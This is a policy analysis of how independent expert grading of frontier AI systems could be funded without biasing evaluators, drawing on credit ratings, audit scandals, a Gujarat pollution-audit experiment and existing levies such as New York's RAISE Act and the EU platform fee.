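Suppose careful graders would pass 52 of 100 answers, and the developer has promised stronger safeguards if the score reaches 50. The evaluator fails five borderline answers that deserved to pass and reports 47. On GDPval, experts disagreed about 29% of the time. If a second team regraded all the answers and disagreed at that rate, it would differ from an honest evaluator on about 29 answers and from this one on about 34. The five extra disagreements could easily be due to chance.

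Reviewers also learn little from the direction of the disagreements. The first evaluator might be stricter in 20 cases and more generous in 14, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance about two times in five. To have even a 50% chance of noticing the bias, reviewers would have to regrade about 520 answers, more than five evaluations' worth. With one grader spending four hours on each answer at $150 an hour, that would cost about $312,000.

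Written reasons for a verdict are of limited help. A long protocol almost always contains something a strict expert could object to, so the evaluator can give a defensible reason for either passing or failing it. Reviewers would do better to pick out the borderline failures and have someone try a few of them in a laboratory, at least where the task has a harmless version.

### Credit ratings and Arthur Andersen

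Finance has the longest experience with evaluations paid for by the organisation being evaluated. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, a model known as issuer-pays. Before the 2008 crisis, the agencies gave their top rating to many securities backed by risky home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it gave its top rating in 2006.

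The best evidence that payment changes ratings comes from the 1970s, when credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so for a while different people paid for ratings of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to the same level once issuers did. The increase was limited to bonds that promised higher fees or were of lower quality, where an agency has most to gain from being generous.

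Griffin and Tang (2012) studied a case closer to expert grading in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* They examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts sold in slices, and found that a leading rating agency had often adjusted its model's result in the issuer's favour. The securities with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. The favourable treatment therefore came from the judgement of the agency's staff rather than from the model.

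Covitz and Harrison (2003), however, examined downgrades of corporate bonds and concluded that the agencies cared more about their reputation than about pleasing issuers. One likely explanation for the difference from mortgage ratings is that thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so no single client matters much, while a small number of banks brought the agencies most of their mortgage business. AI evaluation is more like the mortgage market because it has a few very large potential clients. The mortgage ratings failed partly because the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall, a mistake that honest raters paid by investors could have made too.

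The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the other standard warning. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, slightly more than half of it for work other than the audit.

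Research on auditing is divided over whether such incentives bias findings towards management, although Koivula and Tlaie say it shows that they do so systematically. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditor. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between the fees for those services and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail. Eisenberg and Macey (2004) compared the large accounting firms and found that Andersen's big clients had to correct their accounts about as often as other firms' clients did. That could mean that Andersen was no more compromised than its rivals, or that all the large firms were compromised.

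Andersen did suffer for its conduct. Clients left, prosecutors charged the firm over the destruction of documents, and it gave up auditing in 2002, but by then Enron had collapsed. Enron's bankruptcy exposed Andersen's failure, whereas a wrong claim that a model is incapable of something harmful may never be exposed by a similar event. The error stays hidden unless somebody tries to misuse the model, and then the damage comes before the correction.

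### The case for letting developers pay

Developers can act quickly. Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture within a week of promising to bring in embedded evaluators, and said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the work was important and urgent. By contrast, FAR.AI announced that it had won the EU's tender for similar expertise months after the tender closed.

A paying developer also has a reason to make the evaluation work. It knows which tools the model handles best, and a contract can oblige its engineers to repair a broken test environment within a day. Kalkar and colleagues cite an old argument from the economics of safety that companies know more than anyone else about the risks they create but may spend too little on studying them. Making developers pay for evaluations addresses the underspending, and they can easily afford it. A $198,000 grading bill is about 0.02%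 of the yearly revenue of a system that earns $1 billion. Developer funding also means that taxpayers in one country don't have to fund tests that benefit people everywhere.

Reputation also gives some protection. A developer buys an outside evaluation largely so that customers and governments will believe it, and a report from an evaluator known to be lenient does little to convince them. But this protection depends on readers knowing which evaluators are lenient, which they can learn fairly easily from automatic scores but only with great difficulty from expert grades.

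Anthropic treats direct payment as a temporary solution. According to CNBC, it said in the announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. METR and other nonprofits are discussing doing embedded work with Anthropic at their own expense.

### Which safeguards help

The cheapest safeguard is to fix the fee in advance and have a third party hold it. Kalkar and colleagues propose releasing the money at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection and the delivery of the final report. Payment would depend on whether qualified people did the work and followed a plan submitted beforehand. The developer then can't withhold the $198,000 from an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

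Both Apollo and Kalkar and colleagues rule out paying more for a favourable result. Kalkar and colleagues would also ban bonuses for finding more failures, since these would reward exaggeration. Every contract should include the ban on paying by result, which costs nothing, but a developer can still reward favourable results by renewing only after good reports. In the contractor example, a renewal is worth $40,000 in profit per evaluation.

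Capping the share of an evaluator's income that can come from any one client makes each contract renewal less important to the evaluator. With a cap of 15%, an evaluator could lose its largest client and still keep at least 85% of its income. But if only six large developers buy evaluations, they could provide at most 90% of the evaluator's income, so it would need governments, donors or other customers for the rest. A new evaluator would need a few years of exemption because its first contract would exceed the cap.

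Bans on owning shares can exclude some of the best-qualified people, who come from developers and, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, often can't sell their shares until a certain time has passed. Under Apollo's rule, anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation but can work on others, which seems a reasonable compromise. The rule doesn't cover people who hope to work for the developer later. A one-year wait before taking such a job would help, but evaluators already compete with developers for staff and would have to pay people more to accept the restriction.

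Rotation after a fixed term cancels the $120,000 incentive from that one client, but other developers will read the report too. Suppose four of them each become five percentage points less likely to hire the evaluator, and each would have brought $480,000 in profit:

4 × 0.05 × $480,000 = $96,000

Four-fifths of the incentive to be lenient remains, because the market is so small that future clients will hear if an evaluator is harsh.

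Publication rights raise the chance of exposure. If the evaluator can publish its reasons without the developer's approval, experts elsewhere can challenge them. The gain is smaller for dangerous tasks, where the evaluator has to keep the most informative details secret.

These safeguards are all worth having and work better together, but they leave the developer choosing who grades its system. The more direct remedy is to have someone else choose the graders while the developer still pays. Researchers tested this arrangement on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

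### Anthropic's draft law

The choice of evaluator would matter even more under the AEGIS Act, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which draws on reporting by Politico, describes the main terms. The federal government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would determine whether those conditions existed, and developers might pay the evaluators' salaries. The department would take the case to federal judges in Washington.

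Anthropic defends the bill as a set of sensible policies that it has advocated since June. Truthout objects that the payment creates a conflict of interest. The seriousness of that conflict depends more on who controls the evaluators than on who pays them. If the department selects the evaluators, sets their pay and alone can dismiss them, a developer has little means of rewarding or threatening them. If the developer selects them, the bill would combine issuer-pays with far higher stakes than any current evaluation has. A ten-week halt to a system that earns $1 billion a year would cost the developer about $192 million, nearly a thousand times the illustrative grading cost.

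Paying salaries is also riskier than paying fees, because an evaluator on a developer's payroll gets all their income from one company, while a consultancy can have several clients. The drafters could avoid this by having developers pay the department, which would then employ the evaluators.

The evaluators' decision would depend heavily on expert judgement, because no program can determine whether a model is about to help someone kill 50 people. Bias in that judgement would be very hard to prove.

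### What donors want

Donors don't profit from a good grade as a client does, but one problem with their funding is that it runs out. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered grants lasting at most two years. The smallest, $200,000, would pay for grading one system in the illustrative evaluation. The largest, $5 million, would pay for grading about 25 systems, or two years' work at 12 systems a year, with nothing left for writing tasks or running models.

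Donors also decide which risks get attention. For new benchmarks, Open Philanthropy invited only tests of AI agents, and it was most interested in their ability to do AI research, adapt to hostile environments, undermine human oversight, and carry out cyberattacks. Biology was not on that list. A team of virologists could still apply, but it had to explain specifically how the ability it wanted to measure could lead to catastrophe. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for companies than for nonprofits.

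Such priorities can bias results in the opposite direction to a developer's. Open Philanthropy wanted evaluations that could "rule in" serious risks, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence of danger. This is a sensible scientific aim, but an evaluator that depends on donors who worry about catastrophe may expect an alarming result to help its next funding application more than a reassuring one. There's no good evidence that this has distorted a published evaluation, though such bias would be as hard to detect as bias in a developer's favour. Not telling graders who funds the evaluation would reduce both biases.

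Funding evaluators through donations doesn't remove their personal ties to AI companies either. NPR reports that METR shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. METR disclosed both facts and has since adopted a policy of weighing the skills an evaluation needs against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will almost inevitably have crossed paths during their careers.

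Some donors have a financial stake in the companies under evaluation. Anthropic's announcement of its first large funding round in 2021 named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. All three investors have also funded work that criticises AI companies, and nothing suggests that they tried to influence a grade. But METR bans donations from developers' employees because they gain when their company does well, and so do shareholders. An evaluator could ask its large donors to declare their holdings and publish the answers.

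Depending on a few large donors is risky even if they have no shares. An evaluator with eleven donors may look secure, but if one gives half the money and the other ten give 5% each, the effective number of donors is:

1 ÷ (0.5² + 10 × 0.05²) = 3.6

The evaluator is then about as exposed to losing a donor as one with fewer than four equal donors, and it would have to dismiss much of its staff if its largest donor stopped giving. METR names more than a dozen funding sources, which is encouraging, but readers could judge its exposure better if it also gave each source's share.

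An endowment would solve the problem of short grants and reduce donors' influence. In the illustrative evaluation, grading 12 systems a year costs about $2.4 million. A fund that pays out 4% a year would need $59.4 million to cover that indefinitely, which is somewhat less than the commitments METR raised in six months. However, donors would have to give up control of the money, and few like to give up control of that much.

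The evaluator would still need the developer's cooperation. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test Astra before its release. SecureBio cut back its plans to fit that schedule, but got four days instead of five.

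## Levies and pooled funds

Developers can pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators if they pay into a shared fund and a separate administrator hires the evaluators. Companies can choose whether to join or leave a voluntary pool, while a levy is a legal requirement for every company of a certain kind, with penalties for not paying.

The difference between a levy and a voluntary pool matters most after an unwelcome finding. Suppose four developers share the cost of a voluntary pool equally, and an evaluator reports that one of them has built a dangerous system. That developer can't hire a more lenient evaluator next time, but it can leave the pool, which would cut the fund's income by a quarter. The administrator will know this when deciding whom to hire. Under a levy, the developer would still owe the money.

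Neither a levy nor a pooled fund guarantees evaluators enough access to AI systems. A developer could pay its share every year and still give evaluators only four days with an unreleased system, so a fund needs a separate agreement or law on access.

### A voluntary fund tied to capital spending

In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI (spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips). They estimated that top companies were investing $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compared this with the average audit fee of a large US company. Contributions would grow automatically as developers spent more. Donors could also add to the fund.

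An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie expect this to ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, who would need good security and a record of finding faults in AI systems. It would move them to a different developer after a set period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions. It's unclear what sanction would work on a company that is free to leave.

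Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from TÜV, the German inspection organisations. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers. But boiler owners had a strong reason to pay because an explosion would wreck their own premises, whereas much of the harm from a misused AI system would fall on strangers.

The AI industry already has a small pooled fund. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several donors. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran it at first. Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding the AI Safety Fund to start the fund they propose.

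The AI Safety Fund shows that competing developers will pool money and let an outsider distribute it. But the fund makes research grants, including grants for new ways of testing AI, and its grantees don't have to judge a contributor's next release. The fund's record is therefore little evidence of how developers would react if an evaluation they paid for gave their own model a damaging grade.

A voluntary pool could be the first step towards a levy. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, write that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and later became binding law. They examined fifty older forms of oversight and found that almost all began with a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Their list probably favours arrangements that lasted, so it can't show how often voluntary schemes become compulsory.

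### A compulsory fund with five accounts

Kalkar and colleagues want legislation requiring developers to pay an evaluation fee into a fund in advance. The fee would depend on the expected work, based on factors such as how many model families a company has, how much they have changed and how complex the assessment is. Smaller companies would pay less, on a sliding scale. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and the fund would publish an independent audit of its accounts every year.

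The administrator would sit within the body that licenses independent verification organisations but have its own governance, in which neither developers nor evaluators would take part. It would divide the money among five accounts:

- **Core verification** pays for the evaluations.
- **A protected reserve** pays for repeat tests, responses to incidents and reviews of disputed findings. Neither the funders nor the original evaluators can veto this work.
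- **Shared methods and new entrants** supports training, proficiency tests and reusable methods through temporary grants.
- **Public reporting** pays for combining and publishing results from many evaluations.
- **Administration and oversight** covers security, appeals, audits and the assignment of work.

To win an assignment, an evaluator would submit a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. An independently selected committee would first reject bids with inadequate methods, expertise, staffing or security, then compare prices. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't choose a replacement.

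| Question | AI Assessment Fund | Compulsory fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Developers that join, and donors | Developers, and eventually also companies that use AI |
| What does the charge depend on? | 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI | Expected work, on a sliding scale with no stated rate |
| Who collects the money? | An independent nonprofit | An administrator within the licensing body |
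| Who assigns the evaluator? | The fund | A committee, after evaluators bid |
| What triggers payment? | Not specified | Completion of agreed stages, whatever the findings |
| Who sees the findings? | Not specified | The developer and the licensing body see everything, as do regulators and courts when a problem needs correcting, and the public gets a short statement |

The compulsory fund's administrator would not see any findings. This is sensible, because an administrator who doesn't know which evaluators were harsh can't punish them for it. But the committee would consider the licensing body's reviews of each evaluator's past work, and the licensing body would see the findings. If it disliked a result, it could give the evaluator a poor review and so influence later assignments.

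The fund would also be the main buyer of evaluations. An evaluator that lost one developer's business could look for another client, but it might have to close if it fell out with the fund's administrator. The grants for new entrants would help, though the same administrator would control them.

Some laws already require auditors to be independent but don't provide a way to pay them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois requires the auditors of large developers to be "financially independent" of those companies. That condition is hard to meet if a developer pays its auditor directly, and a pooled fund would be one way to meet it.

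### What a year of grading would cost

Suppose a fund pays experts in four fields, such as biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and AI research, to grade 12 major releases a year. At the $198,000 per evaluation in this report's running example, grading alone costs:

4 × 12 × $198,000 = $9,504,000

The fund would have other expenses too. The table adds the costs of the standing panels, task libraries and repeat grading from earlier sections.

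| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | 48 evaluations × $198,000 | $9.5 million |
| Retainers | 4 panels × 132 members × $300 a month | $1.9 million |
| Training | 4 panels × $792,000, spread over three years | $1.1 million |
| New tasks | 4 libraries × $300,000 | $1.2 million |
| Regrading 10% of the work | 48 evaluations × $18,000 | $0.9 million |
| Computing | 48 evaluations × $15,000 to $300,000 | $0.7 million to $14.4 million |

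The total is roughly $15 million to $29 million, before administration and security. Computing is the most uncertain item because it depends on how long the agents run.

Developers could easily afford this. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the four companies' combined investment plans after their first-quarter results. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05%, a levy on $725 billion would raise about $363 million, which is 38 times the cost of grading and more than 12 times the higher total. Not all of that investment is for developing AI, but even if only a quarter of it counted, the fund would receive about $91 million, three times the higher total.

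A much lower rate than Koivula and Tlaie's $500 for every $1 million invested would therefore be enough. The fund could raise $29 million by charging 0.004%, or $40 per $1 million, on the full $725 billion. Koivula and Tlaie expect the smallest contribution from one company to be $10 million, which would pay for a year of grading in all four fields.

Capital expenditure is also a poor guide to who develops AI, because some leading developers rent much of their computing, and rent often doesn't count as capital expenditure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in 11 months, much of it committed for years ahead. A levy on capital expenditure could charge a cloud company for chips that Anthropic uses, while charging Anthropic little. The fund could also charge for rented computing, but it would have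 to avoid charging both companies for the same chips.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that auditors are more honest when whoever pays them doesn't choose them comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Many polluting plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a trial with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

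The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent staff revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

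Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%, and the auditors' readings bunched just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms. The plants also reduced their emissions, and the dirtiest plants reduced them most.

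This is strong evidence because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system and measured the true values separately. But they introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

### What would work for expert grading

A fund for AI evaluation could adopt random assignment and central payment almost unchanged. Being lenient wouldn't win an evaluator more work from a developer, because the developer couldn't choose it again. However, each field needs several qualified evaluators. If there are six, and a developer gets three disqualified but the most lenient one remains, its chance of drawing that one rises from one in six to one in three. The fund should therefore publish how often each developer objects and how many objections succeed.

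Back-checks are harder to copy for AI evaluations because two careful experts may disagree about the same laboratory protocol, whereas a second engineer who measures the same chimney under similar conditions should get a similar reading. Because of such disagreement, reviewers in the earlier example had to regrade about 520 answers to have even a 50% chance of noticing that an evaluator had wrongly failed five in every 100.

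A fund has the advantage of being able to combine answers from many evaluations. Regrading 11 answers from each of 48 evaluations a year would give it 528 regraded answers, at a cost of about $317,000. It would then have an even chance of detecting a bias of that size among evaluators in general. It still couldn't identify one biased evaluator, because if six evaluators shared the work equally, it would have only 88 regraded answers from each.

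Paying graders more for agreeing with a back-check would probably do harm. Auditors in Gujarat could earn the extra money by measuring accurately, but expert graders could earn it by guessing what most colleagues would say. A specialist who noticed a rare but serious danger that most colleagues missed would lose money. The fund should reserve accuracy bonuses for tasks whose answers can be tested physically, for example by having a laboratory try a harmless version of a protocol.

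It could also use the method that exposed the false readings and check whether many evaluators report scores just below the level at which a developer must add safeguards. Such a pattern would be a reason to investigate, and checking for it would cost almost nothing. With only 48 evaluations a year, though, the pattern might take several years to appear.

### New York's charge on large developers

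New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes a levy on AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies the levy to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue.

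The state's Department of Financial Services will charge these developers "pro rata shares" of the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. If it fails to pay on time, the new oversight office can, after a hearing, impose a charge equal to the amount owed, on top of any other penalty. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

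The Act doesn't define a pro rata share. The department could divide the cost equally or in proportion to revenue, for example, and the choice could make a large difference to a developer that has only just passed the threshold.

None of this money is for expert grading. The office will collect disclosure statements, reports of serious incidents and summaries of developers' own risk assessments, and will publish a yearly report from 2028. The Act does not require it to test systems or hire graders. New York's separate testing centre is funded by the state and donors.

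Legislators could change this with a fairly small amendment. The charge covers the cost of administering whatever obligations the Act imposes, so if the Act required the office to commission expert-graded tests, the office could probably recover the cost from developers without a new levy. The office's current rule-making power is narrower and mainly concerns reporting and publication.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

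The EU has more experience with a levy of this kind. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines a yearly fee for supervising them. Each provider's share depends on its average number of monthly users in the EU. The fee is limited to 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income in the previous year (European Commission, 2023). The AI Assessment Fund uses the same percentage, but of investment instead of profit.

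Under this limit, a company with a billion euros of profit pays at most €500,000, and one that makes a loss pays nothing, however many people use its service. Profitable companies have to cover the share of those that pay nothing, which Meta complained about when it challenged the fee. A similar limit would work badly for AI evaluation, since a developer can lose money for years while building some of the most capable systems.

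In 2025 the levy nevertheless supported the equivalent of 138 full-time staff. They accounted for about half of the €42.56 million spent on the tasks it covers, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Another €9.63 million went on training and outside expertise, including €5 million for the EU's intellectual property office and €3.54 million for nine contracts on subjects such as financial scams and the protection of minors. This spending roughly matches the grading budget above, so a levy can pay for specialist help on the scale that expert grading needs.

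The fees haven't matched the costs well. Euronews (2025) reported that the fees collected in 2023 didn't cover all of the Commission's expenses in 2024. The Commission then charged about €58 million in 2024 for its work in 2025, which cost €15 million less, partly because it hired new staff later than planned.

Meta and TikTok took the Commission to court over their 2023 fees and won on a point of procedure. The Commission had estimated their user numbers with data from two companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb (General Court of the European Union, *TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025). It had set out its counting method in its decisions to individual companies, but the General Court ruled in September 2025 that a method so essential to the fee belonged in a delegated act, a more formal kind of EU rule.

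The court annulled the decisions but found no error in the duty to pay (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). It kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could adopt a proper method. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

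*EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the Commission had given the new method a lower priority. The dispute shows that legislators designing any levy on AI developers should put the formula in the law itself, or state exactly who may set it and how, because a company will challenge any number that raises its bill.

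Google, Meta and some other AI developers already come under the fee because they run large platforms or search engines. It may soon also apply to OpenAI, whose main business is AI, because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). But the fee is unlikely to pay for expert-graded tests of dangerous abilities, since the designation concerns ChatGPT as a search service and the Commission's list of expenses for 2025 doesn't mention such tests.

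### Drug reviews and audit oversight

Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of new drugs. In recent years the fee for an application with clinical data has been more than $4 million, about five times the $792,000 needed to grade one AI system in four fields. Fees now provide about two-thirds of the agency's budget for human drugs. The companies can't choose their reviewers, but they run the clinical trials whose results the reviewers examine.

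The FDA accepted deadlines in return for the money. It aims to finish most standard reviews in ten months and priority reviews in six. Reviews became much faster, but researchers disagree about whether safety suffered.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need a serious warning. FDA staff disputed the data. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most about 56,000. Both findings could be right, because a deadline can cause some bad approvals and still help more patients than it harms.

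The comparison between drugs and AI is imperfect because delaying a drug can directly cause deaths, while a short delay to an AI system usually does less harm. A fund should be wary of promising developers a fixed deadline in exchange for their money. If it does set one, evaluators need an acceptable option other than guessing. Kalkar and colleagues recommend treating "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, which would also stop a developer from getting a pass by withholding information.

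The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors in the US, collects its money by formula. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Public companies pay in proportion to their market value, and securities brokers also contribute. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. Kalkar and colleagues model their fund on the board.

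But the board's fees pay for inspecting auditors, not for the audits themselves, which each company still buys from an auditor it chooses. The board is therefore a precedent for collecting the money and checking evaluators' work, but not for taking the choice of evaluator away from the company.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial company, choose the reviewer and make the company pay, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This separates paying for a review from choosing the reviewer, without a fund. A safety institute could order reviews of suspicious AI systems in the same way if the law allowed it. The arrangement suits occasional reviews better than routine grading, because nobody pays for panels and task libraries between reviews.

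### How a levy can go wrong

A fund that charges per release loses income when developers release fewer systems. Suppose it spends $15.2 million on 12 releases a year and charges $1.27 million for each. If developers release only six, its income falls to $7.6 million. Grading and computing costs also fall by half, but the fund still has to pay for retainers, training and new tasks, so it would be about $2 million short. It would also lose income whenever its findings helped to delay a release. A yearly charge with a reserve avoids both problems.

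Developers will also lobby over the rate. A company that invests $200 billion a year would pay $100 million at 0.05%, so halving the rate would save it $50 million a year. At 0.004%, halving it would save only $4 million. A low rate based on actual costs gives companies less reason to lobby. Every five years, drug companies negotiate their fees and the FDA's targets with the agency before Congress renews them, which gives the companies regular influence over how the FDA works.

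Developers may care even more about what the fund tests. Esposito and Zhang point out that whoever controls a benchmark can shape its results by choosing which abilities to include and when to retire tasks. A developer that persuaded the fund to drop biology, for example, could change the results without influencing any grader. The fund should choose the fields without giving developers a vote, and publish its reasons whenever it removes a field.

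Evaluators and administrators have reasons to let costs grow, since developers pay whatever the fund spends. If the average grading took five hours instead of four, the yearly grading bill would rise by $2.4 million. Competitive bids would limit such increases, but only if enough evaluators took part. The Commission's itemised report on its platform fee is a good example, because the companies that pay can see what each category cost. A levy set at a fixed percentage of investment could raise more than the fund needs. If the fund received $363 million and needed $29 million, its administrators would be under pressure to invent uses for the rest, so the fund should have to return the surplus or reduce the next year's charge.

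A flat fee would burden small developers most. Grading one release in four fields costs $792,000, which is 0.08% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 16% for one that earns $5 million. New York avoids this by charging only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a small company can also release a dangerous system, so the fund should choose which systems to test by their abilities and risks, and have larger companies cover the cost for developers that can't pay.

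The same applies to companies outside the jurisdiction. If three of the 12 releases come from developers the government can't charge, the charge for each of the other nine has to rise from $792,000 to $1,056,000. Evaluators can still test a foreign model if anyone can download it, but they can't test an unreleased one. Domestic developers will object to paying for tests of their rivals, although they may welcome evidence about them.

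Governments can sometimes use access to their market as leverage. China long prevented the US audit board from inspecting auditors there. In 2020, Congress passed a law threatening to ban those auditors' Chinese clients from US stock exchanges, and the board gained access in 2022. A government could make payment and testing a condition for selling an AI system, as New York does with its charge. This works less well against a developer that gives its model away and has no local sales to lose.

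Governments may also divert the money to general spending. The EU assigns its platform fees to supervision, and New York limits its charge to the cost of administering the Act, so neither is supposed to be used this way. A subtler risk is that a government cuts its own contribution once industry starts to pay. US law guards against this by letting the FDA collect drug fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for drug reviews above a set minimum.

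A legally separate fund isn't entirely safe either. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the audit board and transferred its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The provision failed in the Senate because it broke the chamber's rules for budget bills.
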